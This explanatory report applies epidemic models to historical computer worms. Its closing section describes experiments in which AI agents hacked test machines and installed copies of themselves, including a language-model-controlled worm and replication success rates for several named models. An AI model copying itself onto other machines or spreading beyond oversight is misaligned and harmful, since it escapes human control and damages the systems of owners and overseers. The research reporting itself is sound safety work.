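In Manaus, Alexander and colleagues found little difference in infection rates between age groups from 16 to 69, but men caught the virus at about 1.35 times the rate of women, so exposure was somewhat unequal. According to estimates used by Nguyen and colleagues, 34 per cent of the city was still uninfected in mid-August 2020. The basic formula with R0 = 2.3 would leave 14 per cent uninfected, so something else, such as restrictions or unequal susceptibility, must explain the other 20 per cent of the population.

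One can't simply credit those 20 per cent to the restrictions and the 14 per cent to luck, because restrictions work partly by helping more people escape infection by luck. With transmission 30 per cent lower, each infected person infects fewer others before recovering, and by the same formula 36 per cent stay uninfected. If infected people had never recovered, the same restrictions would only have delayed most of the infections they prevented.

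In a population with no protection against measles, the model's mechanism leaves practically nobody uninfected, and the people recorded as escaping infection did so mainly because of earlier immunity, vaccination or isolation. For influenza and Covid-19, the mechanism could have left anywhere from a handful of people to a third of the population uninfected, and the surviving records don't narrow that range much.

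## What happens when hosts stay infected or can be infected again?

Some people escape infection in an SIR epidemic because infected hosts stop being infectious and don't become susceptible again. If infected hosts never recover, the infection eventually reaches everyone. If they recover without immunity, the infection can persist indefinitely. It then eventually reaches nearly everyone, although many people are uninfected on any given day.

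### Hosts that never recover

Setting γ to zero in the SIR equations removes recovery and leaves the SI model. Every host is now either susceptible or infected, so S = 1 − I and a single equation is enough:

I′ = βI(1 − I)

The infected fraction I stops changing only when the right-hand side is zero, which means I = 0 or I = 1. Between those values I rises, so once one host is infected, I can settle only at 1, with every host infected. In the SIR model, by contrast, recovery brings I back to zero, and the model is then at rest however many susceptible hosts remain.

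To solve the equation, take the ratio of infected to susceptible hosts, I/(1 − I). Its logarithm changes at the rate

I′/I + I′/(1 − I) = I′/(I(1 − I)) = β

so the ratio grows exponentially at the constant rate β. If I(0) is the infected fraction at the start,

I = 1/(1 + ((1 − I(0))/I(0))·exp(−βt))

This is the logistic curve, a stretched S. The ratio of infected to uninfected hosts is 1/99 when 1 per cent are infected and 99 when 99 per cent are infected. That is an increase by a factor of 9,801, and the natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the rise from 1 to 99 per cent takes about 9.2/β. In the example town, where β is 0.2 a day, that is about 46 days.

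The last few hosts take a little longer to infect. If the town has one susceptible resident left and 9,999 infected ones, that resident's risk is still only about 20 per cent a day, so infection takes another five days on average. The average time from the first case to the last is about 98 days.

Cutting transmission by 60 per cent was enough to prevent an SIR epidemic in the town for as long as the measures lasted. In the SI model, the same cut lengthens the time infections take to rise from 1 to 99 per cent of the town from 46 days to 115, but everyone still gets infected. The outbreak also cannot die out by chance, because the first patient has unlimited time to infect somebody. Hethcote (1989) notes in *Three Basic Epidemiological Models* that the model has no threshold, so any transmission rate above zero eventually infects everyone.

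Herpes and HIV come fairly close to this model, because people who catch them usually carry the virus for life. But people die, and newborns replace them. If the newborns are uninfected, Hethcote's equations limit the infected share of the population to 1 − μ/β, where μ is the death rate and β is the transmission rate. If each carrier could pass on a lifelong infection once every two years, and the average lifetime were 70 years, the infected share would level off at 97 per cent.

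### A scale from SIR to SI

An SIR epidemic with a very long infectious period is almost an SI epidemic. If β is 1 per day, R0 equals the infectious period in days, and the final-size relation gives the fraction of hosts that escape infection.

| Average infectious period | R0 | Never infected | Infected at the same time, at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 | 20% | 15% |
| 5 days | 5 | 0.7% | 48% |
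| 10 days | 10 | 0.0045% | 67% |
| 100 days | 100 | practically nobody | 94% |
| Unlimited | – | nobody | 100% |

How many hosts escape infection depends on how fast infected hosts recover or die compared with how fast they infect others, not on how many days an infection lasts. Recovery alone is therefore a weak reason to expect that some hosts will escape. If each infected host could infect ten others before recovering, almost everyone in a well-mixed population would still be infected.

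The two right-hand columns approach the SI result at different rates. At R0 = 10, almost 100 per cent of hosts are eventually infected, but even at the peak a third are not carrying the infection. With a 100-day infection, only about 5 per cent of hosts have recovered by the peak, so until then the outbreak looks much like an SI epidemic.

### Recovery without immunity

In the SIS model, hosts recover at the rate γ, as in the SIR model, but go straight back to the susceptible group:

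S′ = −βSI + γI

I′ = βSI − γI

Replacing S with 1 − I gives

I′ = (β − γ)I − βI²

This is zero when I = 0 and also when

I = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0

If R0 is above 1, the infected fraction rises along a logistic curve to a steady level, which epidemiologists call the endemic equilibrium. *Deterministic Models in Epidemiology* (2020) gives an example with R0 = 1.8, in which 44 per cent of the population is infected at equilibrium. If R0 is 1 or less, the infection dies out.

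The formula is the same as for the herd immunity threshold, because in both models the number of infected hosts stops growing when the susceptible fraction falls to 1/R0. In the SIR model, some of the hosts that are no longer susceptible have recovered or died by then, while in the SIS model all of them are infected.

For the example town, with R0 = 2, the equilibrium is 50 per cent infected. On any day 5,000 people have the disease, 500 recover and 500 others catch it. A healthy person's risk is 10 per cent a day, so people alternate between about ten days of illness and ten days of health. Of those who had never had the disease when it reached this level, 5 per cent still have not caught it after 30 days and 0.25 per cent after 60. After 100 days, the expected number who have never caught it is below one.

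A survey on a single day would find half the town uninfected, but almost all of those people would have been infected before. Because the infected fraction never returns to zero, each person's risk accumulates without limit, and nothing guarantees that anyone escapes infection.

Deaths accumulate in the same way. If the disease kills 1 per cent of those it infects, an SIR epidemic in the town kills about 80 people and ends. The SIS infection kills about five people a day at first, so it passes 80 deaths in 16 days.

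Hethcote recommends the SIS model for some bacterial diseases, including gonorrhoea, meningitis and streptococcal sore throat. Reported gonorrhoea cases in the United States rose and fell with the seasons between 1946 and 1984, and the model can reproduce this cycle if β varies over the year. Hethcote and *Epidemics on social networks* (2013) also list plague as an SIS disease. That is an odd choice for an outbreak like the one in Bombay, where most of the reported patients died and so could not be infected again.

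In a finite population, chance eventually ends even an endemic infection. *Epidemic Size in the Sis Model of Endemic Infections* (2007) models the population as individuals, and an outbreak ends when the last infected person recovers. The time this takes increases steeply with population size. With R0 = 2 and a ten-day illness, an infection that has reached half of a population of 20 lasts a little under two years on average. In a well-mixed population of 100, it would last about three million years.

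### Early work on computer viruses

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the SIS model to computer viruses, which then spread mainly on floppy disks. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, call this the first complete application of mathematical models to the subject. Kephart and White used a network with one-way links, since software passes from dealers to users more often than the reverse. They found that when each machine has few links, a virus spreads more slowly and is less likely to take off.

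They used SIS because cleaning a machine did not protect it from reinfection. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) wrote in *Computer Viruses* that a cleaned machine "returns to the pool of uninfected systems". In March 1992, news reports predicted that a virus named Michelangelo would destroy data on millions of computers. Owners rushed to check their machines and found viruses of all kinds. Reports of infection jumped, then fell below their earlier level for a few months. White and colleagues expected infections to rise again, as the SIS model implies after a temporary clean-up. Reports did rise, but in a more complicated way than the model would suggest.

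The simple model fits the very low prevalence of most viruses less well. A virus would settle at 0.1 per cent of machines only if its R0 were 1.001, and many viruses are unlikely to be so close to the threshold by chance. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the slow spread to people exchanging software mostly within small groups. APS Physics' *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* reports a later model by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani, designed to explain how viruses persist for long periods at nearly undetectable levels.

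Serazzi and Zanero also object that the SIR model is often more realistic once a software patch is available. Recovery with and without immunity can occur in the same outbreak. Restarting a server removed the Code Red worm but left the machine open to reinfection, whereas installing the patch protected it.

### When immunity fades or children are born

Many infections lie between the SIR and SIS models, because they leave immunity that lasts for a while. If immune hosts become susceptible again at a rate ω (omega), the equations are

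S′ = −βSI + ωR

I′ = βSI − γI

R′ = γI − ωR

and modellers call this the SIRS model. At equilibrium the second equation gives S = 1/R0, as before. The third gives γI = ωR, so the remaining 1 − 1/R0 of the population divides into infected and immune hosts in proportion to the time that people spend in each state:

I = (1 − 1/R0) × (length of infection)/(length of infection + length of immunity)

Births have the same effect as fading immunity, because susceptible children replace immune people who die. Kermack and McKendrick studied births and immigration in the second paper of their series, *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1932). In the simplest model with equal birth and death rates, the formula above applies, with the average lifetime in place of the length of immunity.

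| Average length of immunity | Infected on a given day in the town of 10,000, R0 = 2 |
|---|---|
| None (SIS) | 5,000 |
| 10 days | 2,500 |
| 100 days | 455 |
| 1 year | 133 |
| Life, with an average lifetime of 75 years | 2 |

If immunity lasts a year, about 13 people in the town fall ill each day, far fewer than during the first wave. That still adds up to nearly 4,900 infections a year, so the average person catches the disease about once every two years.

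The number of people infected with measles at any one time can be much smaller than the number ever infected. Hethcote (2000), in *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*, estimates R0 at about 16 and the infectious period at about a week. With a lifetime of 75 years, the formula gives about 240 infected people in a city of one million. But the average age at infection is 75/(16 − 1), or five years, and Hethcote writes that before the vaccine every child in the United States caught measles.

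The infection takes time to settle at this level. After the first wave it becomes very rare, and births take perhaps 10 or 20 years to supply enough susceptible children for another, smaller wave. In the equations, the infection can survive this gap at any level above zero, but a real infection needs at least one infected person. On the Faroe Islands, with 7,782 inhabitants, the formula would give an average of about two people infected at a time, too few for the infection to last. This fits Panum's finding in 1846 that only the oldest islanders seemed to be immune, apparently because measles had come once, decades earlier, and died out. Births can keep an infection going, but only if the population is large or the infection keeps arriving from outside.

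People whose immunity fades also rarely return to exactly the state they were in before infection. Whooping cough can infect the same person more than once, but Hethcote treats people who have had it before as less infectious the next time. The average infected person then infects fewer others than you would calculate from R0, even after allowing for those who are immune. According to MacTutor's *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, a later paper in Kermack and McKendrick's series analysed experimental epidemics of mouse typhoid, which leaves survivors only partly immune.

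### A race between infection and protection

Hosts can also become immune without having to recover from an infection. A vaccine can protect people before the infection reaches them, and a software patch can do the same for a computer.

The effect of protecting hosts before the infection spreads depends on whether infected hosts recover. In the SIR and SIS models, protecting a share of hosts above the herd immunity threshold also shields the unprotected ones. The SI model has no such threshold. Even if 90 per cent of hosts are protected, the infection eventually reaches all the others, though more slowly than it would without protection.

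More often protection begins after the outbreak has started. Suppose that infected hosts never recover and that a health service protects susceptible hosts at a rate v, so that with v = 0.01 it protects about 1 per cent of the remaining susceptible hosts each day:

S′ = −βSI − vS

I′ = βSI

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

S′/I′ = −1 − v/(βI)

Integrating from the start, when S + I = 1, to the end, when every host is either infected or protected and S = 0, gives

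1 − I∞ = (v/β)·ln(I∞/I(0))

where I∞ is the fraction infected at the end. The outcome depends on the ratio of the two rates and on how many hosts are infected when protection begins. The next table starts with one infected person in the town of 10,000, with β = 0.2, and ignores chance.

| Share of susceptible people protected per day | β/v | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 9,090 |
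| 1% | 20 | 5,680 |
| 2% | 10 | 2,270 |
| 4% | 5 | 138 |
| 10% | 2 | 7 |

Doubling the rate from 2 to 4 per cent a day cuts infections by about 94 per cent. As long as the infected fraction stays small, each initial case leads to about exp(β/v) infections, including itself. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, reached a similar result for software repairs. When repairs reach the local distribution servers without delay, the number of infected machines grows exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the repair rate. They concluded that even worms that choose their targets at random require very fast repair.

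A late start is just as harmful. Without protection, the infection takes about 23 days to grow from one case to 100. If the health service begins only then and protects 4 per cent of susceptible people a day, about 3,120 people catch the disease instead of 138. If protection also cures infected hosts, reaches them at the same 4 per cent a day and starts with the first case, the total falls to about 30.

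Unlike a vaccine, which staff must deliver dose by dose, a warning can spread between computers by itself. *Worm Versus Alert* describes a game in which infected machines send out copies of a worm while alerted machines send out alerts. In the simplest model of this kind, infection and protection each start from one host and grow in proportion to the hosts they already have. If they spread equally fast, each ends up with half the population. If protection spreads twice as fast, only about 100 of 10,000 hosts are infected when both start together, but about 6,180 are infected if protection starts when 100 hosts already have the infection.

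Public health services have won such races against human diseases. When the World Health Organization began its global smallpox programme in 1967, there were about 15 million cases a year. Mass vaccination had not eliminated the disease everywhere, partly because vaccinated people were unevenly spread. Health workers also searched for outbreaks, isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. This approach concentrated protection where the disease was about to spread, which the equations above don't allow for. Smallpox patients also recovered or died, so vaccinators had a limited number of contacts to reach in each outbreak.

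The table below compares the main cases for the example town, with β = 0.2 a day and, where hosts recover, R0 = 2. It assumes that the infection takes off unless protection prevents it and that endemic infections do not die out by chance.

| Case | Does the infection die out? | Infected now, in the long run | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with lasting immunity (SIR) | Yes | Nobody | 80% |
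| Recovery with immunity for a year (SIRS) | No | 1.3% | Nearly everyone, in time |
| Recovery without immunity (SIS) | No | 50% | Nearly everyone, in time |
| No removal (SI) | No | Everyone | Everyone |
| 60% protected in advance, hosts recover (SIR or SIS) | Yes, quickly | Nobody | Very few |
| 60% protected in advance, no removal | No | All of the unprotected 40% | All of the unprotected 40% |

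## Did computer worms reach every vulnerable machine?

Computer worms are the closest recorded tests of the SI model, in which an infection eventually reaches every host. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network without anyone opening a file. Each worm exploits particular software flaws, so its vulnerable hosts are the machines that run the flawed software and lack the patch. A worm has reached saturation when it has infected nearly all of these hosts, even if they are a tiny share of the machines on the internet.

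Researchers measured three fast worms in detail: Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and Witty (2004). Slammer probably infected nearly every vulnerable host, and Witty about nine in ten. Researchers disagree about Code Red's share. Nobody had a list of the vulnerable hosts for any of the three worms, so researchers inferred these shares from network traffic.

### How a random-scanning worm spreads

All three worms found their hosts by random scanning. Internet addresses at the time were 32-bit numbers, so there were about 4.3 billion possible addresses. An infected machine picked one at random, sent an attack to it and moved on to another. Nearly every attempt failed, because most addresses had no machine with the flaw. Whenever an attempt succeeded, the new host began scanning too.

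Suppose an infected machine scans 4,000 addresses a second and 75,000 hosts are vulnerable, roughly the figures for Slammer. About one address in 57,000 belongs to a vulnerable host, so the machine reaches one every 14 seconds. Once the worm has infected half of these hosts, half of the ones the machine reaches are already infected, so it infects a new one only every 29 seconds.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, wrote this as an equation for a, the fraction of vulnerable hosts that the worm has infected:

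a′ = K·a·(1 − a)

K is the number of hosts that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start. The model is the SI equation with K in place of β, so the worm's growth follows the same logistic curve. Uniform mixing is a good assumption for a program that picks addresses at random, though it is a crude one for people.

K depends on the number of vulnerable hosts as well as on the worm:

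K = (scans per machine per hour) × (vulnerable hosts)/(all addresses)

An equally fast worm takes roughly ten times as long when there are a tenth as many vulnerable hosts, but in the model it still reaches all of them.

The model assumes that nobody patches machines or switches them off during the outbreak, and that all infected machines scan at the same constant speed. It also assumes that each copy of the worm tries its own random sequence of addresses. An early version of Code Red gave every copy the same starting value for its random numbers, so all copies attacked the same addresses in the same order and the worm infected few machines.

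### Code Red, July 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software, IIS. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the corrected version of the worm began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, followed it with a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses where any traffic is a sign of something abnormal. Their block covered 1/256 of all addresses, so it received about one in 256 of the worm's scans.

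They recorded 359,104 infected addresses in less than 14 hours. Growth slowed well before midnight UTC, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading. Staniford and his co-authors thought this was because the worm was running out of hosts, and concluded that it "came close to saturating". Their equation, with K = 1.8 per hour, fitted the rise in scanning at one site, and the number of active copies stopped increasing a few hours before midnight.

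Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, disagreed. In the SI model, scanning can level off but never fall, yet the number of scans fell during the last five hours. They proposed that owners were patching and cleaning machines, and that the worm's traffic was overloading some routers and slowing its spread. With S, I and J as fractions of the vulnerable hosts, their equations are

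S′ = −βSI − μSJ

I′ = βSI − γI

β = β0·(1 − I)³

where J is the fraction ever infected. The term μSJ represents owners who patch uninfected machines, and it grows with J because news of the worm spreads as it infects more machines. Owners clean infected machines at the rate γ. The last equation represents congestion: when half of the vulnerable hosts are infected, each one spreads the worm at an eighth of its original rate.

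With the paper's constants (β0 = 0.8, μ = 0.06 and γ = 0.05 per unit of time), the modelled worm had infected only about 60 per cent of vulnerable servers by 19:00 UTC. Without the midnight stop, it eventually infects about three quarters of the hosts, and owners patch the remaining quarter before it reaches them. No host remains vulnerable at the end, so a host escapes infection in this model only if it is patched in time.

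The model matches the fall in scanning, but its several adjustable constants gave it a good chance of doing so. Some of the fall may instead have come from people switching off their computers and going home. Moore and colleagues found that in August the number of active machines rose at about 8 am local time and declined in the afternoon and evening. They suspected that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The fall on 19 July began at about 20:00 UTC, or 4 pm in New York, and 44 per cent of the infected machines were in the United States.

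Zou and colleagues also pointed out that more than 150,000 infected machines had gone quiet before midnight. That count may be too high, because the telescope's main data source failed at 16:30 UTC and Moore's team then relied partly on sampled traffic. A machine that scanned until midnight could have sent its last sampled packet hours earlier.

### What the August outbreak adds

A few machines with wrong clocks kept Code Red alive, and it began to spread again on 1 August. By midnight it had infected about 275,000 addresses.

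After the July outbreak, Moore and his co-authors checked 10,000 of the original victims each day to see whether their owners had patched them. The patched share was 32 per cent before the worm returned and 64 per cent afterwards. If the 32 per cent applied to all the July victims, about 244,000 of them were still vulnerable on 1 August. The worm infected some 30,000 more addresses than that, which suggests that it had missed some machines in July, although changes of address could also explain a difference of this size.

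The growth rates suggest that the worm missed more machines. Staniford and colleagues found that K had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour. Since the worm was the same, they inferred that slightly less than 40 per cent as many machines were vulnerable. If 275,000 infected machines were at most 39 per cent of the number vulnerable in July, then at least 700,000 were vulnerable that month, and the July outbreak infected only about half of them. Either K is a poor measure of the number of vulnerable machines, or Code Red infected a much smaller share of them in July than Staniford and colleagues believed.

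Counting infected machines over longer periods is harder still. Between 2 and 16 August, the telescope recorded two million infected addresses, but never more than about 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. Many internet providers gave a machine a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. The count could also miss machines, because several in the same office could share one address.

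### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which a patch had been available since July 2002. Unlike Code Red, which had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no reply. An infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. In the early phase, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second.

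Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. They report that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red.

On the SI curve, the worm should have gone from one infected host to 90 per cent of 75,000 in less than three minutes. That growth multiplies the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts by about 675,000, which takes a little over 19 doublings, or about 165 seconds at 8.5 seconds per doubling.

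(The published doubling times may be too long. The same analysis gives an initial rate of seven new infections per machine per minute and calls this equivalent to 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds is roughly the time one machine needs to infect one other. A population growing continuously at that rate doubles every six seconds, because new victims start infecting others at once. The 37 minutes for Code Red looks like the same kind of figure, since K = 1.8 per hour gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. With the faster rate, the SI curve for Slammer reaches 90 per cent in about two minutes.)

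Congestion explains most of the delay. Slammer peaked at 55 million scans a second across the internet after about three minutes. About 14,000 infected machines, scanning at the early average speed, could have produced that rate. Additional infected machines mainly competed for bandwidth.

Once total scanning stops growing, each address receives a scan about every 78 seconds on average, however many machines are infected. Adding this limit to the SI curve raises the time to infect 90 per cent of vulnerable machines from under three minutes to about five. Local network failures would have slowed the worm further. Congestion only delayed infection, because infected machines kept scanning.

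### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Moore's group measured how many scans arrived in a few networks of known size and scaled the result up to the whole internet. They then calculated that a worm scanning 55 million addresses a second would cover over 90 per cent of the internet in just over ten minutes. Nobody counted the vulnerable machines to work out what share the worm reached.

That estimate seems cautious. At the peak rate, the worm sends about 33 billion scans in ten minutes, or nearly eight per address. If the scans were spread uniformly at random, they would miss about one address in 2,000. Reaching 90 per cent coverage would take about six minutes, including three for the worm to reach full speed.

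But Slammer did not scan the internet's addresses evenly. Its random-number generator had mistakes, so each copy cycled through only some of them. Different copies started in different cycles, and the researchers were confident that together the copies covered every address. Congestion may also have kept more scans out of some networks than others. The estimate of 90 per cent is therefore plausible, but no direct count supports it.

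The number of infected machines is also uncertain. The monitors, which covered only about one address in 16,000, recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, treat this as a lower bound because some copies never scanned any monitored address.

The formula for K gives an estimate of the vulnerable population. Seven infections a minute at 4,000 scans a second would require about 125,000 vulnerable hosts, and a true doubling time of 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the recorded addresses fell well short of the total, as the researchers expected.

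Within an hour, network operators at many sites were blocking the traffic that Slammer used, which was easy because few important services used the same port (a number that identifies which program on a machine a packet is for). The filters relieved the congestion, but even the earliest came long after the worm had infected almost all the vulnerable hosts. Moore and colleagues concluded that filtering by people had done nothing to limit the number of infected machines.

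The administrators who had installed the patch in the previous six months protected their machines. Those machines aren't counted in the 90 per cent because they were no longer vulnerable when the worm arrived.

### Witty, March 2004

The Witty worm destroyed data on the machines it infected, so it offers a test of whether a deadly infection stops its own spread. It attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems and began to spread on the evening of 19 March 2004, California time, one day after the public announcement of the flaw it exploited.

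According to *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004), each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, overwrote a random piece of its hard disk about 65 kilobytes long, and repeated this until it crashed or someone restarted it. The number of active machines levelled off after about 45 minutes, and Shannon and Moore estimated that the worm had infected at most 12,000. Twelve hours after the start, half of the infected machines were inactive, which the researchers attributed mainly to the disk damage.

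The worm saturated the vulnerable population because it infected new machines much faster than it destroyed old ones. With 12,000 vulnerable hosts, an infected machine needs about 360,000 random scans to hit one of them. Infected machines sent an average of 970 packets a second at the height of the outbreak and 357 a second overall, so an early victim infected another machine roughly every 6 to 17 minutes. If half the machines survive 12 hours and they fail at a constant rate, the average machine lasts about 17 hours. That gives an R0 of about 60 to 170.

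With R0 that high, no vulnerable machine should have escaped by luck. But if each infected machine had crashed permanently after sending its first 20,000 packets, which took between 20 seconds and a minute, it would have infected only about 0.06 others on average, and the outbreak would have ended almost at once.

Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, thought that Witty's author had deliberately made the worm damage machines too slowly to hold back its spread. The small number of vulnerable machines didn't protect them either. Shannon said in San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004) that only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable, "but it nailed just about all of them".

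Kumar, Paxson and Weaver later concluded, in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005), that the Witty worm never infected about 10 per cent of the vulnerable hosts. They reconstructed the random numbers that individual copies had used. Witty built each address from the upper halves of two successive random numbers. Because each number completely determined the next, some addresses came up more than once and about 10 per cent of all addresses never came up.

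If so, there were about 13,300 vulnerable hosts instead of 12,000. The 12,000 figure was based on the assumption that no vulnerable hosts remained once the number of active machines levelled off. That number levels off when a worm has infected every host it can reach, so the estimate leaves out hosts that the worm never scans. Witty may still have infected some machines at the skipped addresses, because certain firewall products also examined packets addressed to other machines.

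The researchers also disagree about how Witty started. The telescope recorded 110 infected machines within ten seconds, and Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had begun with a list of targets or with machines he already controlled. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) argues instead that one infected machine could have started a very fast chain of infections in US Department of Defense networks, where the vulnerable products monitored large blocks of addresses. The way Witty started affected the speed of the outbreak but hardly its final extent. Weaver and Ellis estimated that Witty would have spread worldwide from a single machine in under two hours.

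### Most machines were never vulnerable

Infecting every vulnerable machine would still have left most of the internet uninfected. Zou and his co-authors cite a survey that found about 6 million IIS web servers in June 2001, so the 359,000 machines that Code Red infected equalled about 6 per cent of that number. In *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a discussion on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, one contributor wrote that 350,000 hosts "isn't that big of a number any more". He compared it with the Morris worm of 1988, which had infected an estimated 10 per cent of the internet's hosts.

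A machine that runs other software is immune to the worm from the start and stays uninfected however long the outbreak lasts. This kind of escape is unrelated to the one in the SIR model. The next worm may still infect the machine by exploiting a flaw in the software it does run.

Firewalls protected other machines from random-scanning worms by blocking scans from outside, which were those worms' only way in. This protection was less reliable because some worms could spread in other ways. Nimda, released in September 2001, used at least five, including email, which many firewalls let through. Once inside an organisation, it could infect machines that an outside scan would never have reached. Which hosts a worm can reach therefore depends on how it spreads as well as on which flaw it exploits.

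The three fast worms are also a biased sample. Zou and his co-authors noted that new viruses and worms appeared almost every day and that few spread widely. Researchers are unlikely to write a paper about a worm that infects 50 machines and then disappears, so the best-documented cases make saturation look more common than it was.

### WannaCry and Conficker

Some vulnerable machines escaped the WannaCry worm because its code contained a way to shut it down. The worm began to spread on 12 May 2017, encrypting files on Windows machines and demanding payment for their release. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address the same day, and new copies that received a reply shut themselves down. By then the worm had spread to many countries, and early estimates put the total at over 200,000 infected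 machines.

Hutchins's action did not repair the flaw, but it greatly reduced transmission and gave the owners of uninfected machines time to install a patch that Microsoft had released in March. Nobody knows how many vulnerable machines avoided infection this way, because there was no count of them beforehand.

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and infected millions of Windows machines. Security companies and researchers took over many of the web addresses that its authors could have used to send it instructions. This limited what the authors could do with the infected machines but left the worm installed on them. About a million machines were still infected about six years later.

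Zou and his co-authors expected cleaning and patching to eliminate every worm eventually. Judging by Conficker, this can take years, because many owners never notice the infection. Conficker ended mostly because people cleaned or replaced infected machines, which reduced the number infected at any one time but not the number ever infected. Code Red also persisted for a time. Staniford and his co-authors saw it return every month after July 2001, whenever the date in its code allowed it to spread again.

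Countermeasures came in time to protect many machines from Code Red when it returned in August, and probably from WannaCry, but too late for nearly all the machines vulnerable to Slammer.

| Worm | Vulnerable hosts when it began | Speed | Share of vulnerable hosts infected | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | At least 359,000, perhaps 700,000 | Under 14 hours | Between about half and nearly all | A stop date in its own code; patching before its return |
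| Slammer, 2003 | Roughly 75,000 to 125,000 | About 10 minutes | Over 90%, inferred from scanning | Filters, after saturation |
| Witty, 2004 | About 13,300 | About 45 minutes | About 90% | Disk damage, filters and cleaning, after it had run out of hosts it could reach |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Unknown, but millions | Months | Unknown | Slow cleaning and replacement of machines |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Unknown | Over 200,000 machines within days | Unknown | Registration of the web address in its code, then patching |

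## How far has self-copying AI spread in experiments?

In a test network of 33 machines, an AI system installed copies of itself on about 20 within a week, without human help. In separate experiments, an instruction spread between AI assistants until it reached 60 to 100 per cent of a group of 30. Both populations were tiny compared with those that computer worms have infected, and the researchers made them easy to infect, so one cannot simply scale the percentages up to the internet.

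All of the experiments use AI agents, which are programs that let a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, run commands, edit files and send messages. The experiments differ in what spreads. A whole AI system can install itself on a new machine, which is self-copying AI in the strict sense. An instruction can pass between agents that stay where they are. Or an agent can adopt a forbidden strategy that another agent was following, although nobody designed that strategy to spread.

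### Whole systems copied to new machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe a worm controlled by a language model. Unlike Slammer, which carried one fixed attack, it worked out a separate approach for each machine. The researchers, mostly at the University of Toronto, released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The average run produced about five generations of copies, and the longest chain had seven.

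(The paper also states that the worm took control of 73.8 per cent of the network. That figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of flaws that the worm identified correctly. As a share of the 33 machines, it is 70 per cent.)

The researchers had planted at least one flaw in each of the 33 machines and used no security software to stop the worm. The machines it missed were therefore still vulnerable, unlike the servers that had been patched against Slammer. On average, the worm failed to take control of about ten machines. It took control of another three but failed to install a copy on them. It could retry difficult targets, so 61.8 per cent is the share infected after a week, not a final size.

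The worm was slower than earlier worms. It made about three copies a day across the whole network, while a single machine infected with Slammer found a new victim about every 14 seconds. But the set of machines it could infect was less fixed, because it exploited three flaws that became public only after the language model's training had ended. A list of vulnerable machines drawn up at the start of an outbreak could soon be out of date.

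A language model of this size needs a powerful graphics processor, so copies on machines without one sent their questions to a model running elsewhere. At the start of each run, that model ran on machines outside the test network. If defenders cut off every machine that ran the model, the remaining copies would have nothing to direct them. Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralize the worm therefore seems too strong.

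Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested complete copies in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to break into a second machine and get a language model running there. A run succeeded if the new copy of the model answered questions.

| Model in control | Successful runs, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
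|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves, because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT and Claude on their own servers, so those models installed a copy of Qwen instead. The success rates are for models from early 2026 and are likely to be out of date, because they rose quickly between releases. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of its runs.

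Air and colleagues then used successful copies of the larger Qwen model to attack further machines. The success rate was 19 per cent for the first step, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. If each copy made only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. At a 19 per cent success rate, a copy would need to attack more than five machines to produce one further copy on average, and at 6 per cent it would need to attack about 17. R0 therefore depends on how many machines each copy can attack before somebody removes it, which the experiment did not measure.

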